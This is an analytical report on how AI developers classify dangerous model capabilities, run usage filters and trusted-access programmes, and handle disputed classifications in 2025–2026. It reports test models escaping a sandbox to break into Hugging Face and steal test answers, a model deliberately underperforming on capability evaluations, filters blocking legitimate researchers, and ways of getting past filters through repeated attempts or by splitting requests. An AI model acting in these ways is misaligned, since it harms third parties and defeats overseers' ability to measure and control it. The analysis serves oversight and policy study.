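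The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. For eight weeks they came to a laboratory for four hours a day. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use such models. The participants received no protocols and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant reagents.

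The trial centered on a series of three tasks that together imitate making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assemble two pieces of DNA called plasmids, and produce a virus of a type often used in gene therapy. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the trial's five individual tasks. The gap was widest in cell culture, at 68.8 against 55.3 per cent, but fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the work, with a larger share succeeding at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

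After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. A company that wanted to place its model below a threshold could quote the completion rates, while a more cautious company could quote the top of the interval. OpenAI's threshold requires the help to be "meaningful", and neither figure would settle whether it was.

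The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Because the real figures were so much lower, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. If a doubling counts as dangerous, and the false-alarm rate is the usual 5 per cent, someone who started with the invented example's 30 per cent probability of danger would still put it at about 22 per cent after this result. By this crude calculation, which ignores the evidence from the separate tasks, eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people gave about as much reassurance on the main question as the hurried tests in the invented example.

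Some evidence suggests that the participants did not get everything they could from the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of sick cells is an obvious thing to ask about. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But greater effort might not have changed much, since people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and the models often supplied incorrect DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial also did not include everything an attacker would have to do, since the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to buy materials or join the steps into one project.

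The trial used mid-2025 models, mainly Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and others of that generation. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, the companies had moved on to newer models. The trial is useful evidence of how poorly test scores can predict practical help, but weak evidence about the abilities of any model released since. A company that waited for a trial like this before every release would fall several months behind its competitors, so companies understandably rely mostly on quicker tests.

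### Precautionary classification

If a company can neither prove nor rule out that a model has a dangerous capability, it may treat the model as having reached the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model met the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had been able to rule this out for earlier models but could not for Opus 4.

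Google DeepMind handled a similar problem differently with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025. The company sets an alert level somewhat below each of its Critical Capability Levels as an early warning. It reported that Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with such weapons, but did not claim that the model had reached the Critical Capability Level itself. The advantage of an alert level is that the company defines it before testing the model. "Cannot rule out" has no such definition, so a company can decide after seeing the results how much doubt is enough.

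OpenAI made a precautionary finding about Astra in August 2026 and later replaced it with a definite one. It had treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity that February. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. It mentioned internal tests from the past few days and assessments by experts but published no scores, so outsiders could not tell whether Critical capabilities had only just become hard to rule out or Astra almost certainly had them.

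After the announcement, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. It took these steps partly because of the classification and partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the announcement, reported that a significant number of tasks were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and that the monitoring took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

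On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and this time it described the evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. This was weak evidence because the threshold concerns unknown flaws, and OpenAI also worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. Its staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In this test, Astra took control of the software far more often than OpenAI's previous model had, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

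The strongest evidence came from expert-led tests of a well-defended browser and operating system. Astra found new flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in the operating system that together let an ordinary user take complete control of it. These tests were much closer to the threshold's wording than ExploitBench was.

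OpenAI did not name the browser or the operating system. This may have been necessary to protect their users while the makers fixed the flaws, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well defended the products were. OpenAI also did not report how many attempts Astra needed or how much the experts guided it, although the threshold requires a model to work without human intervention. Even if everything in the announcement is accurate, it gives evidence about one browser, one operating system and V8, and readers must take OpenAI's word that these amount to "many" systems. There is less reason than usual to suspect the company of overstating the evidence, since it was placing its own model in the more restrictive class.

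The published record can also change after the decision. OpenAI published its system card for Astra with the model on 3 September. On 22 September, it added a note that it had updated some of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (OpenAI, 2026). The card's appendix now has Astra's results on the new versions. Publishing updated results is good practice, but anyone studying a release decision has to work out which results the company had at the time.

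OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a definite answer. This was possible because a company can safely test a real cyberattack on its own copy of a browser. It cannot safely test a biological weapon, so a precautionary biological classification may stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

In 2026, Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The model needs the CB-1 safeguards either way, so the conclusion that it has not reached CB-2 most needs checking. That conclusion is also harder to support. A model that helps with known weapons has probably passed most of the tests of basic skills, so those tests can no longer be evidence that it lacks the higher capability. No one could run a trial in which experts try to make a new pathogen, either. The conclusion therefore has to depend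 largely on harder proxy tests and specialists' judgments of the model's answers.

### Does "cannot rule out" mean anything?

One objection to precautionary classification is that the threshold will eventually stop separating one model from another. No test can rule out a capability completely, and the remaining doubt grows as models improve, so a company will eventually be unable to rule out danger in any new model. A company could also say it "cannot rule out" danger whether it thinks the chance is 5 per cent or 90 per cent. And precautionary classification lets a company take credit for caution without having to admit that it has built something dangerous.

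The usual reply is that the burden of proof belongs on whoever claims that a model is safe, because the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 20 times as much harm as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth having whenever

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/21, or about 5%

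On these figures, the company in the invented example should apply the safeguards even after a clean result from its stronger tests, because a 12.5 per cent chance of danger remains. Under this rule, the threshold becomes a limit on how likely the danger may be. Outsiders would know what "cannot rule out" meant only if a company chose that limit and published it.

A better argument for the reply is that companies have more incentive to test well if safeguards are due unless they can show that a model is safe. Weak tests should then count against a company, and one that wants to avoid the expense has to test harder. If safeguards are due only when a company has proof of danger, the company benefits from weak tests because they clear more models. In the invented example, cutting the detection rate from 70 to 40 per cent raised the number of cleared models from 720 to 810 out of 1,000.

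This works only if a company has to show that its tests were good enough, and the existing procedures do not clearly require that. OpenAI can clear a model on its automated scores alone. It took on the burden of proof for Astra only after the model had performed very well on the company's own tests, when it said that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. If its testers had elicited the model's capabilities poorly, the scores would have been lower and the question might never have come up.

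Precautions are also easier to take when they cost little. A filter for biology questions costs money and annoys some researchers, but the company can still sell the model. OpenAI's framework prescribes a much more drastic measure at Critical, a halt to development. While Astra's status was uncertain, OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls. It may have regarded those controls as the safeguards the framework called for. But a company could also treat "cannot rule out" as a separate, milder class, taking some of the measures due at a threshold and postponing the most expensive ones.

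## How usage policies sort requests and users

A developer can classify a model as dangerous and still sell it. OpenAI did this in February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It explained in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had designed the safeguards to obstruct attackers while trying to make the same capabilities as easily available as possible to defenders. Once a model like this is on sale, the company has to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, and trusted users from untrusted ones.

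### What the rules prohibit

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), a short set of rules that took effect on 20 November, bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", including biological weapons, and "malicious or abusive cyber activity". Both bans depend on what the user is trying to do. OpenAI also defines cyber abuse for members of its trusted-access programme, which gives vetted users help that the public can't get. The definition covers "dual-use" activities if the user has malicious intent, has no authorisation, or goes beyond the authorisation they have.

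Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. It bans finding or exploiting flaws in a system "without authorization of the system owner". It exempts work on the user's own systems, work with the owner's permission, and bug bounties, in which companies invite outsiders to look for flaws. It also bans modifying, designing or testing biological agents "to adjust or optimize" properties such as lethality or transmissibility, but has no matching exemption for authorised biological research.

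Anthropic also sorts cybersecurity requests into classes. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defined prohibited uses as activities that are almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware. The other blocked class, "high-risk dual-use", also has clear defensive applications, according to Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme. Everything else is open to all users. The table shows roughly how the classes work under Anthropic's current programme.

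| Class | Examples in cybersecurity | Who can get help |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, extortion, denial-of-service attacks | Nobody in the programme |
| Dual-use | Malware analysis, authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Vetted users, depending on their tier |
| Permitted | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, sorting security alerts | Everybody |

The filters don't match the policy exactly. Anthropic tells users that a blocked request does not by itself mean they have broken the rules. A company may want its filter to block more than the policy prohibits, because the filter can't tell whether a user has permission to test a system.

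### From a refusal to a suspended account

The first safeguard is training the model to refuse certain requests. This works poorly against a user who lies convincingly. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

A request filter is separate from the model, so persuading the model does not turn the filter off. When the filter in Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocks a request, a weaker model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 answers blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers blocked biology requests. This is less annoying than a refusal, and a user with a simple question may get an equally good answer.

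Companies also look for patterns across an account. *Cybersecurity checks* describes OpenAI's procedure for business customers. OpenAI can temporarily withdraw access to the model if suspicious activity passes unpublished thresholds. If a customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Without these identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. Customers can appeal to regain access before a seven-day period ends. OpenAI admits that it may occasionally flag legitimate research, but expects the checks to affect only a small portion of traffic.

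Account review is harder when the developer has agreed not to retain a customer's data. For these customers, OpenAI adds blocks on individual requests, which can interrupt an answer.

### Who gets trusted access, and on what evidence

Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, has had two tiers since August 2026. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Several of OpenAI's general models refuse its members less often. Daybreak Red also covers authorised attacks, including penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. Red members can use the specialised model GPT-5.6 Cyber, but need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Astra refuses Red members less often but keeps its standard safeguards for Blue members.

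Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid account, verify their identity and register a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. Organisations may have to describe their security work and show that they are trustworthy. OpenAI decides who gets access, and buying a contract does not guarantee it. The company considers factors such as identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last of these presumably favours established firms over unknown researchers.

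Anthropic publishes much more about the evidence it wants. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. One of them, Defense Access, is open to individuals and organisations, who verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks, and each can have up to 75 approved users. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

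Specialized Access covers test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and is limited to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government. It describes no such involvement in the other two tiers.

The companies can check who an applicant is more easily than whether each later job is legitimate. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within the permission they were given. A dishonest employee at an approved firm could still attack a system without permission, and the AI developer would have to detect the attack from the account's activity. This is one reason Anthropic generally requires members to let it retain their data.

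Anthropic may also reject an honest applicant for reasons beyond the applicant's control. It considers, among other factors, whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

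### One model, two products

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, which goes further than giving some users fewer refusals. In April 2026 it gave an early version of Mythos to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. It wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers got similar models, as it explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. In June it released the next version to the public as Fable 5, with extra safeguards, and to approved organisations as Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

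Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes Anthropic as calling the two September versions "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable 5.1 can find flaws in software, but when asked to write exploits or carry out penetration tests, it passes the request to Opus models, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Mythos 5.1 keeps its full cyber capabilities and has a separate verification programme for the life sciences. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November.

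Under a capability threshold, Fable and Mythos belong in the same class because they are the same model. Anthropic judges Fable safe enough for the public because of its filter. Anyone who gets past the filter has much of the capability that Anthropic reserves for vetted users.

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June because of a jailbreak, a way of getting past the safeguards. When the model returned in July, its new filter blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. This is a good result against one known technique, but it doesn't show how well the filter would block techniques that nobody has reported yet. Repeated attempts could also defeat the filter. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per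 cent chance of getting through at least once. The filter therefore needs to be backed by account review that stops repeat attackers early.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks for a program that reproduces a software flaw the maker has already announced and fixed. A defender might use it to check whether their company's machines are still vulnerable, but a criminal might use it against people who haven't installed the update, so the request can be harmful even though the flaw is public. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in only 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

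Anthropic's policy allows a defender to request an exploit if they own the machines or have permission to test them. Fable still blocks exploit-writing, so the defender needs trusted access, but it is unclear which tier they need. Defense Access includes "validation" of flaws, while "exploit development" requires Red Team Access, and the most convincing way to validate a flaw is often to exploit it. OpenAI's tiers overlap in a similar way, since Blue covers checking that a repair works and Red covers checking that an exploit works. Two reasonable reviewers could put the same request in different tiers.

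A vaccine researcher might ask why one strain of a virus spreads more easily than another. If she only wants to predict next winter's outbreak, she isn't modifying or testing anything, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's policy seems to prohibit the question. But weakening the virus for a vaccine would mean adjusting its virulence, which Anthropic's policy prohibits if read literally. Anthropic presumably didn't mean to ban vaccine development, and researchers can apply to its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI's ban on weapons development wouldn't apply to her.

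In practice, the filter matters more to a biology researcher than the policy. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security, so Opus 5 would probably answer her question instead. Vetting would establish that she works at a real laboratory, but the answer would be just as useful to someone who stole her account.

A harmful project is hardest to catch when the user splits it into harmless questions. Each question belongs in the permitted class, so a filter that checks them one at a time would allow them all. To detect the project, the company has to keep records and connect requests made over days or weeks. thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 users had to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic later allowed eligible customers to use Fable 5.1 without this retention while it prepared a system that would store the data on infrastructure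 the customers control.

Even when a developer connects a user's requests, a student who spends a month learning about computer security may look much like an attacker preparing a break-in. An attacker could also divide the questions among several accounts, which Anthropic prohibits but has to detect, or among several companies' models, in which case no single company would have all the questions to examine.

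### Fifty thousand false alarms

Filters have a further problem, which is that almost everybody they examine is innocent. Take an invented example in which a model receives 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious. The filter catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest:

malicious requests flagged = 100 × 0.95 = 95

harmless requests flagged = 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

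share of flagged requests that are malicious = 95 / 50,095 ≈ 0.2%

Only about one in 527 of the filter's flags is correct, even though the filter seems very accurate. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless request in 100,000.

The developer has to decide who should bear the burden of these errors. It could block every flagged request, which would inconvenience about 50,000 people to stop 95 malicious requests. It could have staff review each flagged request first, but at five minutes per request this would take about 520 people working eight hours a day. Or it could loosen the filter. If the looser setting catches 80 per cent of malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of harmless ones, false alarms fall from 50,000 to 5,000 a day, but 15 more malicious requests get through each day.

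The looser setting allows 3,000 more harmless requests for every extra malicious one. That could be a good trade if the malicious requests are for crude malware, which criminals can get elsewhere, but it would be a terrible one if a single request could provide the missing step in making a biological weapon. A company can therefore have good reason to accept far more false alarms in biology than in other subjects.

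Security professionals and biologists probably cause a large share of the false alarms, because their ordinary work resembles what the filters are designed to detect. If they can prove who they are once through trusted access, the company can keep a strict filter for everyone else. This arrangement is hardest on legitimate researchers who can't supply the evidence, such as those without an institution. Both companies, for example, generally limit access for offensive security work to organisations.

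The burden also depends on what happens after a flag. thezvi defends Fable 5's broad filters by arguing that Anthropic would not have released Mythos to the public without them. On this view, a user whom the filter sends to Opus for 5 per cent of requests should compare this with using Opus for all of them. This is a good argument for releasing Fable with an imperfect filter, but it doesn't show that the filter has to be as broad as it is. thezvi also calls the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad and thinks Anthropic should try to reduce that share to 1 per cent and then 0.1 per cent.

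### Published figures and complaints

The 5 per cent figure comes from *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, in which Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The figure includes correct triggers, so it isn't a false-alarm rate. But if malicious users are anywhere near as rare as in the invented example, nearly all of the affected sessions were harmless.

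An average over all users is also a poor guide to any one profession. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained soon after the June release that standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards. His experience is consistent with Anthropic's figure. If most people never ask about biology, the filter could interrupt an immunologist constantly and still affect fewer than 5 per cent of all sessions.

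Anthropic replied to such complaints that it had deliberately started with cautious settings and would reduce the false alarms over time. In September, the company claimed in *Made with Fable 5.1* that it had cut false positives by 60 per cent in cybersecurity and by 85 per cent in biology and medicine. News reports differ on what the second figure covers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) applies it to medical or biology questions, while eWeek applies it only to benign medical queries. The change would help a doctor in either case, but it might not help an immunologist if eWeek is right.

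Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Such complaints give Anthropic a commercial reason to loosen its filters as well as a reason to improve them, and the published percentages don't distinguish loosening from improvement. Anthropic says that part of the September improvement in cybersecurity came from letting Fable users look for software flaws. That change moved requests from the blocked class to the permitted one, so false alarms would have fallen even if the filter had become no better at telling users apart.

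In November, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 had produced about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with a drop of about 60 per cent in cybersecurity and 40 per cent in biology. It told customers that the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security. If so, this is an improvement. But Anthropic did not give the starting rates alongside these reductions, so researchers can't use them to work out how often Fable will block harmless work. Multiplying the September and November figures for cybersecurity would also be a mistake, because the first counts false positives and the second counts all blocks.

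Another complaint concerned a safeguard in Fable 5 that deliberately gave worse answers to users who asked for help developing advanced AI models. Anthropic had described the safeguard in the system card, but users couldn't tell when it was active. Critics objected that it hindered legitimate research and made it impossible to measure the model's real performance. IlSoftware.it reports that Anthropic accepted it had underestimated the need for transparency and agreed to show users when the safeguard stepped in.

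### What outsiders can see of the sorting

Anyone can read the usage policies, and OpenAI publishes a log of changes going back to 2021. Anyone can also send a model harmless requests and count the refusals, now that Fable shows when a safeguard has intervened. Measuring how many harmful requests get through is much harder, because OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic bans jailbreaking without its prior authorisation. An outsider who tests the filters properly without the company's permission risks losing their account.

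Companies keep most filter settings secret, partly for a good reason. If OpenAI published how much suspicious activity leads to a suspension, attackers would stay just below that amount. But secrecy also lets a company loosen a filter without changing its written policy, for example after losing customers to a competitor.

Exceptions are similarly hard to check. OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some rules case by case. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, as it explains in *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026). Outsiders can learn from the policies that exceptions are possible, but not who has one or on what terms. They also can't compare how a company treats two customers who break the same rule when one pays far more than the other.

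Even the company doesn't know how many malicious requests its filters miss, because the filters don't distinguish those requests from harmless ones. It can estimate the number by testing the filters with its own harmful requests, but these will mostly resemble attacks its staff have already thought of.

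## Disputed classifications, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders can seldom check a classification, but companies sometimes publish enough for outsiders to dispute it. Four such disputes took place between August 2025 and July 2026, over models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the July 2026 dispute, over OpenAI's models, the critics thought that a model belonged in a different class. In the other three, they argued that the company had not done what its own rules required, and the company replied that the rules did not require it.

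The Midas Project, a campaigning group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, took part in all four disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the group's account of three of them. Because the group looks for broken promises, it may be too quick to find them, and in places the companies' own documents do not quite support its claims.

### What "in conjunction with" meant

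OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for models classified as High in cybersecurity, including some against misalignment, or misbehavior by the model itself. The misalignment safeguards apply when OpenAI uses such a model on a large scale inside the company.

OpenAI set this out in a table, listing the duty in the safeguards column without any condition. In the next column, on risks, OpenAI explains that a model able to get round its monitoring could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. The dispute was about whether the phrase in the risk column limits the duty in the safeguards column.

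On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity capability. The evidence for that classification was mixed. The model was the first to pass all three tests that OpenAI regarded as necessary but not sufficient for High. In the most realistic test, a set of simulated computer networks, it completed 12 of 15 attacks, up from 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. But an attack counted as completed if the model succeeded once in 16 attempts, and OpenAI acknowledged that the networks were not defended as a hardened target would be. Irregular, an outside security company, ran its own test of multi-stage attacks, and the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI therefore called the classification precautionary and wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High. Sam Altman omitted that caveat when he announced that the model "hits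 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

The critics mostly accepted the High classification. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex is also good at coding*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for treating the model as High when it could not rule that out. The critics objected instead to the absence of the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI had raised the matter itself in the model's system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and might give the impression that any High model needed these safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

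The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53, a California law that since January had required large developers to follow their published frameworks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, as writing that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz agreed. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. It said that the model had shown no long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

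The critics' reading fits the text better because OpenAI put its condition in a sentence about risk and put no condition on the duty to apply the safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also listed these safeguards among the measures required at High in April 2025, when nobody had anything to gain from either reading. It included the word "probably", however, so OpenAI's wording was not perfectly clear even then. OpenAI's reading also has some support, because the company describes the safeguards in that column as "risk-specific", and if the risk arises only with autonomy, a model without autonomy doesn't create it.

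In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that readers might think the safeguards were required. Gallagher loosely paraphrases this as an acknowledgment that OpenAI's measures might not appear to meet the required standard. In a separate passage, though, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring of internal use, which looks for problems after they occur, would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. If the safeguards were required, then, the monitoring alone would not have met the requirement.

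### Whether the model lacked autonomy

OpenAI read the duty as exempting GPT-5.3-Codex only if the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it admitted that it had no robust test for that. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Mowshowitz objected that if OpenAI could not rule out High autonomy, it should have treated the model as having it. OpenAI had just applied this standard to cybersecurity, where it put the model in the stricter class because of its doubts, but it did not do the same for autonomy.

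The system card has evidence for both sides. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tested the model early, observed that it was still making progress on difficult security tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI took the simulated attacks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". Irregular's testers, however, had to get the model going again when it asked for hints or gave up, which is evidence that it was not very autonomous.

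A third tester, Apollo Research, found that the model sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities, which is a reason to distrust low scores in general. In some cases the model reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. Apollo also warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was of this type.

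OpenAI's two findings are also hard to reconcile. One way for a model to be High is to automate a whole cyber operation against a reasonably hardened target, and OpenAI said it could not rule this out. A model that could do this would almost by definition have long-range autonomy. Almost the only difference between the two capabilities is that OpenAI's definition of autonomy includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

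OpenAI could have made its case within the framework, which lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that a report on misalignment safeguards may rely on. Under the critics' reading of the three disputed words, OpenAI would have had to write that report, set out the evidence and persuade its own Safety Advisory Group that the safeguards were sufficient, whereas under its own reading it needed no report.

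Outsiders could establish what the rule was and that OpenAI had no direct test of autonomy. OpenAI did not disclose what the Safety Advisory Group saw, how close the proxy results were, or when it "recently" noticed the ambiguity. If it noticed only after deciding that the model would be classified as High, it already knew which interpretation it needed. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a later version of the framework.

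### The models that attacked Hugging Face

The question of autonomy came up again in July, when two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been treating GPT-5.6 as High. Several policy experts thought the attack showed Critical capability, which would have obliged the company to halt further development.

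Nolan (2026) collected experts' views in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*. Calvin thought it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model met the definition of Critical, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, came to the same conclusion on "a plain reading". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

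The incident fits one of the two Critical criteria better than the other. The first criterion requires exploiting unknown flaws in "many" systems, but the incident involved few. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to fetch software packages. They had then used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Johnston conceded that the criterion's phrase "of all severity levels" left room for doubt, because OpenAI might require a flaw that gives deep control of an operating system.

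His doubt does not apply to the second criterion, which is about attacking hardened targets in new ways, given only a general goal. OpenAI's staff had given the models hacking problems to solve. The models inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions and found a way in without being told to. This is close to what the criterion describes. Someone who disputes the label could still argue that Hugging Face was not a hardened target, or that using stolen passwords is not new. They could also point out that OpenAI's threshold applies to a single model, while at least two took part and OpenAI did not separate their work in its statement.

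The models had reduced cyber refusals during the test, which is how OpenAI is supposed to test for its thresholds. This made the incident more relevant, so the reduced refusals would not have worked as a defence.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the Critical threshold. It promised a technical report, and on 28 July it added that it would hold a review under the framework with the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee once its investigation was complete. It described the unreleased model as a research prototype that it had never intended to release and had now deactivated, encrypted and closed to researchers.

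OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, whether or not it plans to release them, so being a prototype does not exempt a model from the Critical threshold. The framework also covers significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. It is less clear whether OpenAI had to formally classify an experimental model before anyone tested it. Where coverage is ambiguous, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision.

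OpenAI does not seem to have ever announced a classification of the prototype. On 18 August it described the incident and the first evidence about Astra as two separate developments. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical and called it the first model it was designating at that level, so it had not given the prototype that designation. It may have examined the prototype and judged it High, or decided that a deactivated model did not need to be classified. Switching the prototype off was roughly what a Critical finding would have required, but OpenAI did not have to explain how it read the threshold. Outsiders would have learned from an explanation what to expect of the next model.

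Johnston also returned to the February argument, in which OpenAI had maintained that the misalignment safeguards depended on long-range autonomy. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. "So where are the safeguards now," he asked. This complaint is stronger than the first because it accepts OpenAI's reading of the rule. Like the first, it is weakened because the public could not tell how much of the long attack was carried out by GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI had formally treated as High. OpenAI said that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off for the test. It accepted that it needed stronger monitoring of internal testing, but did not say that its own policy had already required it.

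### An old assessment for a new Gemini

The dispute involving Google was about how old its evidence was. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company assessed every new frontier model for its first release. It also assessed later versions if they had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", but did not have to repeat steps where the previous assessment was "still appropriate".

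On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning before it answers. According to Gallagher, the new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google DeepMind had reported those evaluations in November 2025 in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

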